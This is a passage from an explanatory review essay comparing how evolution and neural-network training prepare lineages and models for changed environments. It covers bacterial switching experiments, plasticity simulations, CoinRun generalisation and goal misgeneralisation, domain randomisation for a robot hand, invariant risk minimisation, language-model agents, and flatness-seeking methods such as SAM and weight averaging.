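The researchers traced this ability to a gene whose protein limits cellulose production. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a sequence of seven DNA letters near the start of the gene. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so seven extra letters shift the grouping of every letter after them, and the cell starts making cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because 21 extra letters make seven complete groups. The more copies there are in a row, the more often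 copying errors add or remove one.

The common ancestor of the final lineages already made errors of this type in the gene three times as often as the original strain. One extra copy of the sequence multiplied the rate by another 150, and five extra copies brought it to more than 10,000 times the original rate. Once switches of this kind became common, the risk of extinction per switch fell from 26% to 10%. If those risks stayed constant, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches would rise from about 5% to 35%.

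The gene became error-prone over many steps. Before the surviving lineages spread, it had gained 24 mutations in or just upstream of it. Each had caused a switch between the two forms, so each was useful as soon as it appeared. Some damaged the protein, and others compensated by making cells read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as in the original strain. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to copying errors, so the compensating mutations also made the seven-letter duplication more likely.

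Barnett and colleagues then made the competition harder. They founded 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, reduced the population size by a factor of 30, and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed at the next switch. The lineages that lasted had gained copies instead. After ten switches they averaged eight extra copies, and some had 16.

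This mechanism prepares a lineage for a change it has met many times. It doesn't make an individual cell robust, because a cell with the wrong form still does badly and only its mutated descendants recover. How common the mechanism is depends on past switches, so it would be just as common if the researchers had planned to stop switching the next day.

Some evidence suggests a wider benefit. When a change in the number of copies caused the switch away from cellulose, 21% of the new genotypes had also picked up another mutation, compared with 6% for other kinds of switch. The researchers tested a sample of these extra mutations, and some improved growth. They suggest that lineages that switch early have more time to adapt to other features of the broth. They also suggest that a bacterium with several error-prone genes could produce combinations suited to entirely new conditions, but the experiment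 did not test this.

### Plasticity that selection works against

Organisms can also cope with change through plasticity. A plant that grows thicker leaves whenever the air is dry can do well in both wet and dry years without any genetic change. Its genotype is therefore robust to that change.

But if each plant lives through only one kind of year, selection has no direct reason to favour plasticity. In a dry year, a plastic plant with thick leaves does no better than one that always has thick leaves. If the ability to respond has a cost, the plastic plant does worse. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated this situation with 1,000 organisms whose trait follows the rule

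trait = a + b × cue

where the cue is a signal from the environment, a is the trait's baseline and b is how strongly the organism responds. Each of ten environments had its own cue and its own best trait, and a larger response carried a larger fitness cost.

When the environment changed about every 4,000 generations, populations first reached the best trait through changes in both a and b. They then lost their plasticity, which itself reduced fitness, but kept the same trait. When the environment changed every generation, they evolved a plastic response that suited all ten environments, even though each individual experienced only one.

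An example with two environments shows why. The cues are 1 and −1, the best trait value equals the cue, and a and b both start at 0. Suppose selection changes a and b by 0.1 for each unit of error, in whichever direction brings the trait closer to its best value.

| | Trait before selection | Best trait | a after selection | b after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment (cue = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
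| Second environment (cue = −1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The environments push a in opposite directions, so its changes cancel, but a stronger response helps in both, so the changes in b add up. If the environments keep alternating, b approaches 1 and the genotype suits both, apart from a small reduction due to the cost. If the first environment lasts for thousands of generations, the trait reaches 1 and selection then has time to replace the response with a higher baseline, so b is back to about 0 when the cue changes.

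SGD would take exactly these steps with half the squared error as the loss, a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per minibatch. Rago and colleagues make this comparison themselves, calling the amount a population changes genetically in each environment its learning rate. They report that lowering the mutation rate had a similar effect to changing the environment more often. They also report that plasticity evolved even when competing lineages never coexisted for long. Plasticity evolved because populations adapted too slowly under selection to finish adapting to each environment before the next one arrived.

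The result requires a cue that reliably indicates the best trait. If the cue were misleading in a new environment, responding strongly to it would make the organism worse off.

Living organisms show a similar effect. *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga* describes lineages that grew for 400 generations in fluctuating conditions. Plasticity increased in 11 of 16 lineages, stayed the same in two and decreased in three. In the matching stable environment, plasticity increased in four lineages and stayed the same in the other 12.

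### Cases where selection fails to prepare a lineage

Rago and colleagues calculated that plasticity was the better long-term strategy in all their simulations, including those where it did not last. So the strategy that is best for a lineage over many environments can still lose to one that does better in the current environment.

Mutation rates give another example. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured which mutation rate made digital organisms adapt fastest, then examined whether natural selection would arrive at that rate. The organisms were self-copying programs like those in the "survival of the flattest" experiments. Selection did not arrive at the best rate on rugged fitness landscapes, which have many separate peaks.

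Suppose one lineage has an average of 0.1 lethal mutations per offspring and another has 0.01. The first loses about 10% of its offspring each generation and the second about 1%. If the two start out equally common and are otherwise equal, after 50 generations the second will outnumber the first by about 90 to 1. The first lineage might be quicker to find a higher fitness peak, but if the search takes hundreds of generations, it will probably disappear before it gets there.

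In the experiment by Barnett and colleagues, the high mutation rates were an advantage within days, because a lineage that failed to produce the right mutant died at the end of the round. Selection can also act on the size of genetic changes. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations of protein evolution by Earl and Deem in which selection favoured larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further.

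Even if past conditions prepare a lineage for one type of change, they can leave it less prepared for another. *A tradeoff between robustness to environmental fluctuations and speed of evolution* (Schmid, Paniw and colleagues, 2019) modelled species with different life cycles. Long-lived adults and dormant offspring, such as seeds that wait in the soil, kept populations large when conditions varied from year to year, but these populations evolved slowly when the environment kept changing in one direction. Dormant seeds carry genes from earlier years, so each year's selection changes only part of the population. Species that matured early and died young coped best with long, gradual change, but their populations shrank more during ordinary fluctuations and early in a lasting shift.

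Robustness can trade off against evolvability. In a warming climate with variable summers, a species with a large seed bank may survive each bad summer while its adaptation falls further behind the warming trend.

### Is evolvability a by-product?

Many biologists doubt that selection favours evolvability for its own sake. Barnett and colleagues summarise the usual objection that a mutation which only makes future adaptation easier brings no benefit now. A population can therefore lose it by chance, and selection will remove it if it lowers current fitness. Selection between lineages could preserve it, but is usually much weaker than selection between individuals. Brun-Usan, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Development and selective grain make plasticity 'take the lead' in adaptive evolution*, also say that researchers widely accept that evolvability brings little immediate advantage.

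The critics argue that organisms are evolvable because of features that arose for other reasons. For example, *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists gene duplication among the processes that could produce modularity even if it gave no direct advantage. A modular organism might adapt more easily, even though selection never favoured it for that ability.

Barnett and colleagues reply that a mutation can bring an immediate benefit and also affect later evolution. In their experiment, many different mutations could produce the required form and were immediately useful, but they differed in how easily the lineage could switch back. For example, a cell could stop making cellulose by losing an extra copy of the seven letters or by breaking its cellulose machinery. Either change gave it the required form, but most of the extinctions that still occurred late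 in the experiment resulted from broken machinery. Selection between lineages could therefore act on these differences without their disadvantaging any cell.

Barnett and colleagues enforced extinction strictly, and they think such stringent selection is probably rare in nature. Their best natural example is disease-causing bacteria, which face repeated attacks from the immune system and often pass only a few cells to the next host. Many of these bacteria have error-prone repeated sequences in the genes that affect their contact with the host. Before this experiment, Wagner (2022) wrote that there was little experimental evidence that evolvability evolves because selection favours it.

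A long-running experiment with *E. coli* shows that evolvability can at least affect which lineage wins. Two types that eventually took over the population were less fit, early on, than two types that later died out. But the eventual winners had more potential to adapt (Akst, *Evolvability, observed*), as researchers found by restarting evolution many times from each type. This doesn't settle why they had that potential. They may have got it by chance, along with mutations that were useful for other reasons.

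Even if the critics are right about the cause, the lineage could still be prepared for new changes. In Rago and colleagues' simulations, plasticity was a by-product of slow adaptation, since selection opposed it in every environment. Yet it produced genotypes that worked in all ten environments. awenonian's argument rules out selection for a benefit that has not yet occurred, but not by-products like this one.

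### Survivors of past changes

Species that survive a change can seem to have been prepared for it even if nothing prepared them. Suppose 1,000 plant species live in a warm region, and ten of them happen to tolerate frost because they store sugars that help them in droughts. A severe frost kills the other 990. Every remaining species tolerates frost, though selection had never favoured frost tolerance before then. A botanist who later sees only the survivors might conclude that evolution had favoured robustness to cold. This is close to awenonian's suggestion that optimisers seem to aim at robustness because people reserve the word for cases that held up.

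In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) distinguishes this kind of filtering from cumulative selection. A stack of increasingly fine sieves lets only the smallest beads through, but it doesn't make any bead smaller, and the last sieve alone would give the same result. In cumulative selection, new variation keeps appearing and each improvement builds on earlier ones. Arthur counts SGD as cumulative selection because it makes repeated small changes to the same parameters.

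Filtering can only preserve what already exists. If ten unrelated disasters each kill a random half of the species, only about one species in 1,000 will survive them all. In Arthur's example, a billion individuals who each make a billion random guesses at a sequence of letters could expect to find one about 12 letters long. A search that keeps each correct letter would find a 23-letter sequence in about ten minutes, at one guess per second. Filtering can therefore reasonably explain why a species survived one frost, but it is a poor explanation for a complex mechanism that handles many different changes.

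The bacterial experiment included both processes. The deadline filtered out failed lineages, and the survivors' descendants replaced them and kept mutating. Barnett and colleagues worked out that without replacement, all four groups would have died out early.

Suppose a developer trains 100 neural networks, waits for the data to change, and keeps the three that still work. Those three are robust to that change, but their survival is not evidence that training favoured robustness. Testing that would require examining all 100 as they were before the change. Barnett and colleagues could make the equivalent comparison because they froze a sample of every colony they selected, including those from lineages that later died out.

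## Do networks trained in many environments hold up in new ones?

With neural networks, researchers can choose the training environments, stop the training, and then score every network in environments it has never met.

### Games with generated levels

Computer games suit these experiments because a program can generate any number of levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents, which are networks that choose actions, to play a game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward.

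Each game level can count as an environment, and the program that generates the levels can count as the source. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They trained another agent on a new level in every round of play, for a total of about two million levels. All the agents played for the same number of time steps. The researchers then tested them, without further training, on new levels from the same program.

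| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new level every round | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent almost never failed on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between the two failure rates had almost closed. The agent needed far more levels than the 59 environments that were enough to give confidence in a solution fixed in advance, because training had fitted the agent to the same levels it did well on.

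The number of training levels needed to perform equally well on new ones also depended on the game and the network. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes. A simpler network trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels still did slightly worse on new levels than on those it had trained on.

Sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one during training also helped. For agents trained on 500 levels, this raised success on new levels more than weight decay or several other standard remedies for overfitting did. Rewarding the agent for less predictable choices worked about as well. Random moves probably help because they take the character into situations it would otherwise avoid, so the same 500 levels provide more varied experience.

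*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 16 games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

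These results agree with the theory of environments drawn from one source. Training on many independently drawn levels prepared the agents for new levels, while long training on the same few levels did not. But the same program generated the training and test levels, so the source never changed.

### When the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place, against a wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

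Training on more levels of the original kind could not have prevented this, because going to the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward on every such level. An agent that trains on 100,000 different layouts has still met only one arrangement of coin and wall. The training would also have gone the same way wherever the researchers planned to put the coin afterwards.

The researchers then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. Suppose that an agent that always runs to the right misses half of the randomly placed coins. If 2% of the training levels have such coins, the agent loses 1% of its possible reward, and training can recover that 1% by making the agent respond to the coin. If no levels have them, the agent loses no reward by ignoring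 the coin, so learning to respond to it would not increase the reward.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it, so the test scores need careful interpretation. A paper also titled *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it 59.13% of the time. A program that moved right and jumped at random, without looking at the screen, collected it 55.50% of the time. The paper suggests that the agent's small advantage may have come only from its skill at avoiding hazards. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. In either case, a success rate above 50% reflects very little robustness to the coin's position.

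Training does not have to include every position the coin might later take. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in it, even though most of the test positions never occurred in training. The small variation in training was enough to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall.

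A little variation in training helped less in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. These agents kept relying on the corner's location until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always led to the cheese. So we can't predict what an agent will do when a feature changes more just from the number of training environments, or just from the fact that the feature varied among them.

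When training doesn't settle which feature a network should follow, the outcome depends on the network's built-in preferences. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished between colour and shape, so we can't tell from the training which one the designers meant.

Agents can fail in the same way when familiar objects become more or less common. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them.

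### Randomised simulations

Robotics researchers often train a network in simulation and then use it on a real machine. This is always a change of environment, because the simulated friction, masses and camera images never match reality exactly. In domain randomisation, researchers prepare for this change by varying the simulation's settings at random during training. They hope that a network that copes with all the simulated versions will also cope with the real environment.

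Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI used this method in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network only had to learn how to make the hand turn them. Training started in one simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. An algorithm then repeatedly tested the hand with one property, such as friction, set to the edge of its current range. It widened the range if the hand did well and narrowed it if the hand did badly. By the end, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², compared with 9.8 on Earth, and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

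The researchers compared this with ranges they had chosen manually, using a simpler task in which the hand turns a block to a series of target positions. The maximum score was 50 positions in a row.

| Training | Average score in simulation | Average score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened further, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

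The first two networks did about equally well in simulation, but the one trained on wider ranges did much better on the real hand. Each network had only ten trials there, but the difference is large compared with the uncertainty. The third row is weaker evidence for the value of variety, because that network also had much more training.

On a Rubik's cube with built-in sensors, the best network completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 moves in a difficult test sequence. It completed the whole sequence in two of ten trials and at least half of it in six. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the sequence.

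Randomisation made an even clearer difference to the separate network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Without randomisation, the network's orientation estimates were off by about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested the hand with disturbances they had not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves under each disturbance, but they didn't measure how much its performance dropped, so the tests don't show how robust it was.

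A robot hand could cope with an unfamiliar cube by using movements that work on any cube, such as always gripping firmly. It could also adjust its movements to how the particular cube behaves. The OpenAI network did at least some adjusting. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, but its internal memory changed with what happened during a trial.

The researchers tested this adjustment in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers suddenly changed the simulated physics, the next flip took longer and was more likely to fail, but performance then recovered. Erasing the network's memory also slowed the hand for a while, even though the physics stayed the same. Another network, given only this memory, could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the cube was larger or smaller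 than average, but only after the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds.

In the terms of the LessWrong dispute, the network is still one solution that withstands a change, like a plant that grows thicker leaves in dry air without changing its genes. But a network that adjusts needs time and informative feedback, so adjusting can't help if the first mistake after a change is fatal. When one of the hand's joints stopped working during a trial, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the hand never did as well as an undamaged one.

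### Looking for what stays the same

Domain randomisation mixes the training environments together. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed recording which environment each example came from, so that a network could learn to rely only on relationships that hold in every training environment.

The paper's test used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). In the two training environments, colour predicted the correct label better than shape did. The test environment reversed the relationship between colour and label. The researchers designed the task so that the best possible classifier using shape alone would be right 75% of the time in all three environments.

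Suppose that colour gives the right answer for 90% of the images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the new one. Training on the average loss favours colour, which is right 85% of the time in training, and the network then fails in the new environment. But colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this difference. It divides the network into a part that extracts features from the input and a classifier that turns them into an answer, and it requires the same classifier to be the best possible one for those features in every training environment. Colour doesn't meet this requirement, because the best classifier would give the answer that colour indicates a probability of 90% in one environment and 80% in the other.

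The condition is hard to impose exactly, so researchers usually replace it with a penalty. They minimise the average over environments of

loss + λ × ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the classifier is the best one for an environment, this gradient is zero there. The penalty looks much like the one that Smith and colleagues derived for small steps of SGD, which depends on the squared gradient of each batch. But ordinary batches mix examples from all the environments. Their gradients differ mainly because of which examples happened to be drawn, so SGD's penalty has little connection with differences between environments.

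In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, and d others have one that varies with the environment. If the inputs are a linear function of these features and the network extracts them linearly, IRM generally learns to rely only on the stable features when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, the solution that best satisfies IRM's own criterion relies partly on the unstable features.

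An example with two unstable features, u and v, shows why. The label is 1 or −1, and the table gives each feature's average value when the label is 1. When the label is −1, the averages have the opposite sign.

| | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second training environment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| New environment | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Neither u nor v has a stable relationship with the label, but their sum does in both training environments. If the noise is also the same, IRM accepts the sum as a reliable feature, and it points to the wrong label in the new environment. A third training environment where u and v both average 1 would rule it out, because the sum would then be 2 instead of 4. No other combination of u and v would have the same average in all three. Photographs may have thousands of unstable features, so by this count IRM could need thousands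 of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed unlimited examples from each environment, so collecting more data from the existing environments would not help.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear networks is worse for IRM. They construct a network that uses only the stable features on almost all inputs like those in training, and uses the unstable ones everywhere else. Its penalty is so small that IRM's objective hardly separates it from the right solution. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it gives nearly the same answers as a network from ordinary training, and it can be wrong almost every time if the unstable relationships reverse. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training would find it. Ruling it out would require training environments that cover roughly the whole range of possible ones, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out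 that ordinary training could then be expected to do as well as IRM.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can also miss natural invariances in very simple problems, and can do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They add that it is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

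Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM and many competing methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, each containing several environments. They found that careful ordinary training on the average loss matched the best results then available on all seven. Part of the earlier confusion came from how researchers chose the final version of each network, and they argue that a method for unseen environments is incomplete unless it includes a way to make that choice. Their finding is evidence against the idea that the special methods of the time could get much more out of varied data than ordinary training could. Since ordinary training used the same varied data, the benefit of training in varied environments isn't in question here.

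### Language-model agents

Researchers now ask the same questions about language models that act as agents, for example by carrying out household tasks in a text game. The largest comparison of this kind covered here is *RLVE* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train four language models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. Each environment gives problems whose answers a program can check. It then tested the models on 50 environments held out of training. All four models did better on these as the number of training environments grew.

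This is a harder test than new CoinRun levels because the held-out environments contain different kinds of problems. But they still have the same format as the training environments, so the result may not hold for tasks with different tools or rules.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others that required different background knowledge and actions. Performance in the unfamiliar environments rose by an average of 3.32 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 3.44 points for one with 7 billion, but stayed well below performance in the training environment. The results varied a lot with the test environment, and training sometimes made an agent worse in environments it hadn't trained in. Both models are small by current standards, so larger models may not show gains of the same size.

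An agent can do poorly on a new task even in a familiar setting. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, on tasks such as cleaning or heating an object and putting it somewhere. The agent generally did well on new examples of those tasks, but it did worse on two kinds it hadn't trained on, succeeding in only 58.1% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 36.0% of those that involved placing two objects. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to explore and learn from its experience during use, improved these results by 23% and about 14%. As with the robot hand, some of the robustness came from adjusting to the new conditions.

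The kind of environment matters as well as the number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), from Meta, reports that agents did better in unfamiliar domains when their training environments gave them more information to process and required more planning. These are correlations, so they don't establish that either property caused the improvement. The paper also recommends lightly randomising what the agent observes, which is a form of domain randomisation. It found that some preparatory training on chosen domains helped agents retain what they knew but made them worse at domains left out of that training.

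Researchers still consider the problem unsolved. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents usually train in a few fixed environments and often fail badly when the rules change. It also argues that more data from the same environments would not fix this. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), warns that agents may learn only surface patterns if their environments are too similar. In CoinRun, the coin's position was such a pattern.

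### What good performance forces an agent to represent

Wentworth hoped for "selection theorems", or theorems about the kinds of agent that selection favours. Nayebi (2026) proves several results in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that he presents as theorems of this kind. They show what information an agent must keep track of if it does well on average across a family of tasks.

The tasks are bets about what will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose a door opens 80% of the time when someone turns the handle. The best strategy is always to bet that it will open, which wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets this way 90% of the time wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Its regret is the share of the possible success that it loses:

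δ = 1 − 0.74/0.80 = 0.075

If m is the distance between the true probability and 50%, and w is how often the agent makes the worse bet, then

δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

With m = 0.3 and w = 0.1, this again gives 0.075. Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can make the worse bet when the odds are clear. Suppose its average regret is 0.015, and half of the bets have probabilities at least 0.3 away from 0.5. On those bets, it can choose the worse side at most 4% of the time on average.

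This implies that an agent with low average regret can't often confuse situations that call for opposite bets, even when telling them apart takes memory. For example, an agent might face two identical-looking doors, one that opens 80% of the time and one that opens 20% of the time. It can tell them apart only by remembering which corridor it came through. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way at both doors, and its regret averages 0.375 whatever it bets. Similarly, if the rules switch between two regimes and the best bet switches with them, the agent has to keep track of which regime it is in. The robot hand's memory of the cube's size fits this result, although the experiment was not a test of the theorem.

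The agent doesn't have to represent differences that don't affect its bets. It makes the same bet whether a door opens 60% or 90% of the time, so even perfect betting doesn't reveal which probability is right. Nayebi shows that we can recover the probability by also having the agent choose between the door and lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

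Another theorem concerns agents that can observe everything relevant about their surroundings. Each goal requires the agent to commit in advance to one of two predictions, for example that a button will turn on a light at most 40 times in 100 presses, or more than 40 times. If an agent has low average regret over all such goals, one can estimate from its choices how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with greater precision as the number of attempts grows. In this sense, the agent must have a model of its world. The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that never change.

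Nayebi also derives a form of modularity. If the tasks fall into separate groups, an agent with vanishing regret must retain the distinctions that each group requires. This result concerns what information the agent retains, so it doesn't imply that separate parts of a network handle separate groups of tasks.

All of these results assume an agent that already has low regret. They don't show that SGD or evolution will produce such an agent, or that it will do well on tasks outside the family. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that runs to the right and avoids every obstacle has no regret, so the theorems don't imply that it represents the coin.

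They may not require it even when a few training levels have the coin elsewhere. Nayebi's limit on how often an agent can confuse situations within one group of tasks is inversely proportional to that group's share of all tasks. With an average regret of 0.015 and odds as clear as those of the two doors, the limit is 4% for a group that includes every task. For a group that includes only 2% of them, the limit is 200%, which rules out nothing. Average regret would have to fall to 0.0003 to bring the smaller group's limit down to 4%.

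## Do flatter networks cope better with changed data?

Awenonian suspected that robustness is the same thing as breadth. If so, making a network flatter should help it cope with changed data, and of two networks that do equally well on present data, the flatter should do better when the data change. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on image classifiers.

### Training for flatness

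Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set it the task of minimising

max L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

where ε is a change to the parameters and ρ is the largest change allowed. A narrow valley scores badly because some point within ρ of its bottom has a high loss.

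Finding the exact worst point would be slow, so SAM approximates it. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g on a minibatch and move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss is close to a straight slope over that distance, this is the worst nearby point.
2. Compute the gradient of the same minibatch at the new point.
3. Return to θ and take an ordinary downhill step, using the gradient from step 2.

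In the earlier model f(x) = a·b·x, suppose the input and the correct output are both 1, and training has reached a = 10 and b = 0.11. The gradient there is about (0.011, 1.0). With ρ = 0.05, SAM's uphill move leads to about (10, 0.16), where the gradient is (0.096, 6.0). SAM therefore reduces a about nine times as fast as gradient descent would. With small steps, it keeps bringing a and b closer together and tends towards the flat solution (1, 1). As with evolution strategies, this extra flatness doesn't make the model more robust to new inputs.

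On CIFAR-10 photographs, SAM reduced one classifier's error from 2.2% to 1.6%, even though Foret and colleagues gave ordinary training twice as many passes through the data to make up for the second gradient SAM computes at each step. The test photographs came from the same distribution as the training photographs, and the theorem that motivates SAM also assumes that new data come from the training distribution.

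In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Schapiro and Zhao (2024) tested eight versions of SAM on shifted data without training on the new distribution. On average, the original version outperformed the Adam optimiser by 4.76%, and the strongest versions outperformed Adam by 8.01%.

### Averaging the parameters

Another way to find a flat solution is to average the parameter values that training passes through. Suppose a model has one parameter, its loss is low between −1 and 1, and training passes through −0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.2. If a change in the data moves the low-loss region to between −1.3 and 0.7, the average is still inside it, but the last value, 0.9, is not.

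Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind in *SWAD*. It averages snapshots of the network's weights taken after every update, whereas an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), usually averages fewer than ten. Averaging begins when the loss on held-out validation images stops falling, and ends when that loss stays 20% or 30% above its value at the start of averaging.

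Cha and colleagues measured flatness on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They moved a fixed distance from the solution in random directions and averaged the rise in loss. SWAD found flatter solutions than ordinary training, SAM or SWA in every comparison.

They then trained networks on all but one domain in a collection, such as everything except sketches, and tested them on the left-out domain. The table shows the average accuracy on left-out domains across five collections.

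| Collection | Ordinary training | SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 70.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 46.5% |
| Average | 63.3% | 66.9% |

Longer training accounts for some of the gain. On DomainNet, Cha and colleagues trained for three times as many steps as the earlier study that supplied the figures for ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 44.0% when they reran it for that long. Across all five collections, their reruns averaged 64.2%, which reduces SWAD's advantage from 3.6 points to 2.7.

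In a separate comparison on PACS, they checked whether any method that improves accuracy on familiar domains would do as well.

| Method | Familiar domains | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| CutMix (mixes patches of different images) | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| SAM | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

CutMix helped on familiar domains but hurt on new ones, so SWAD's gain doesn't come just from learning the familiar domains better. SAM's solutions were also flatter on average than those from ordinary training, but its 0.2-point gain on new domains was not statistically significant.

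*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) examined this difference between SAM and averaging. It reports that SAM's solutions were at least about as flat as those from a moving average of the parameters, yet did worse on new domains. This is close to a comparison of equally flat solutions, and it counts against flatness as the explanation for averaging's success. The paper instead proposes that averaging cancels errors that differ from one set of parameters to another. It predicts that averaging helps when new inputs look unfamiliar, but not when a feature's relationship to the correct answer changes.

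### What the theory can guarantee

Cha and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss in a new domain. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is the sum of the worst training loss near the solution, half the average divergence between the old domains and the new one, and an allowance for sampling error. If the new domain shares no images with the old ones, the average divergence is 2, and half of that is already the largest possible loss. The bound then places no limit on the loss in the new domain, however flat the solution is. Cha and colleagues also assume that the same rule links images to labels in every domain.

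Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, connected sharpness to changes in the data more directly. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells and let ε be the most that the loss can vary within a cell. With high probability,

loss on new data ≤ training loss + M·d + 2ε + sampling term

where M is the largest possible loss and d adds up the changes in each cell's share of the data. If a shift moves examples only within their cells, then d is zero. Slightly tilted handwriting might be a shift of this kind.

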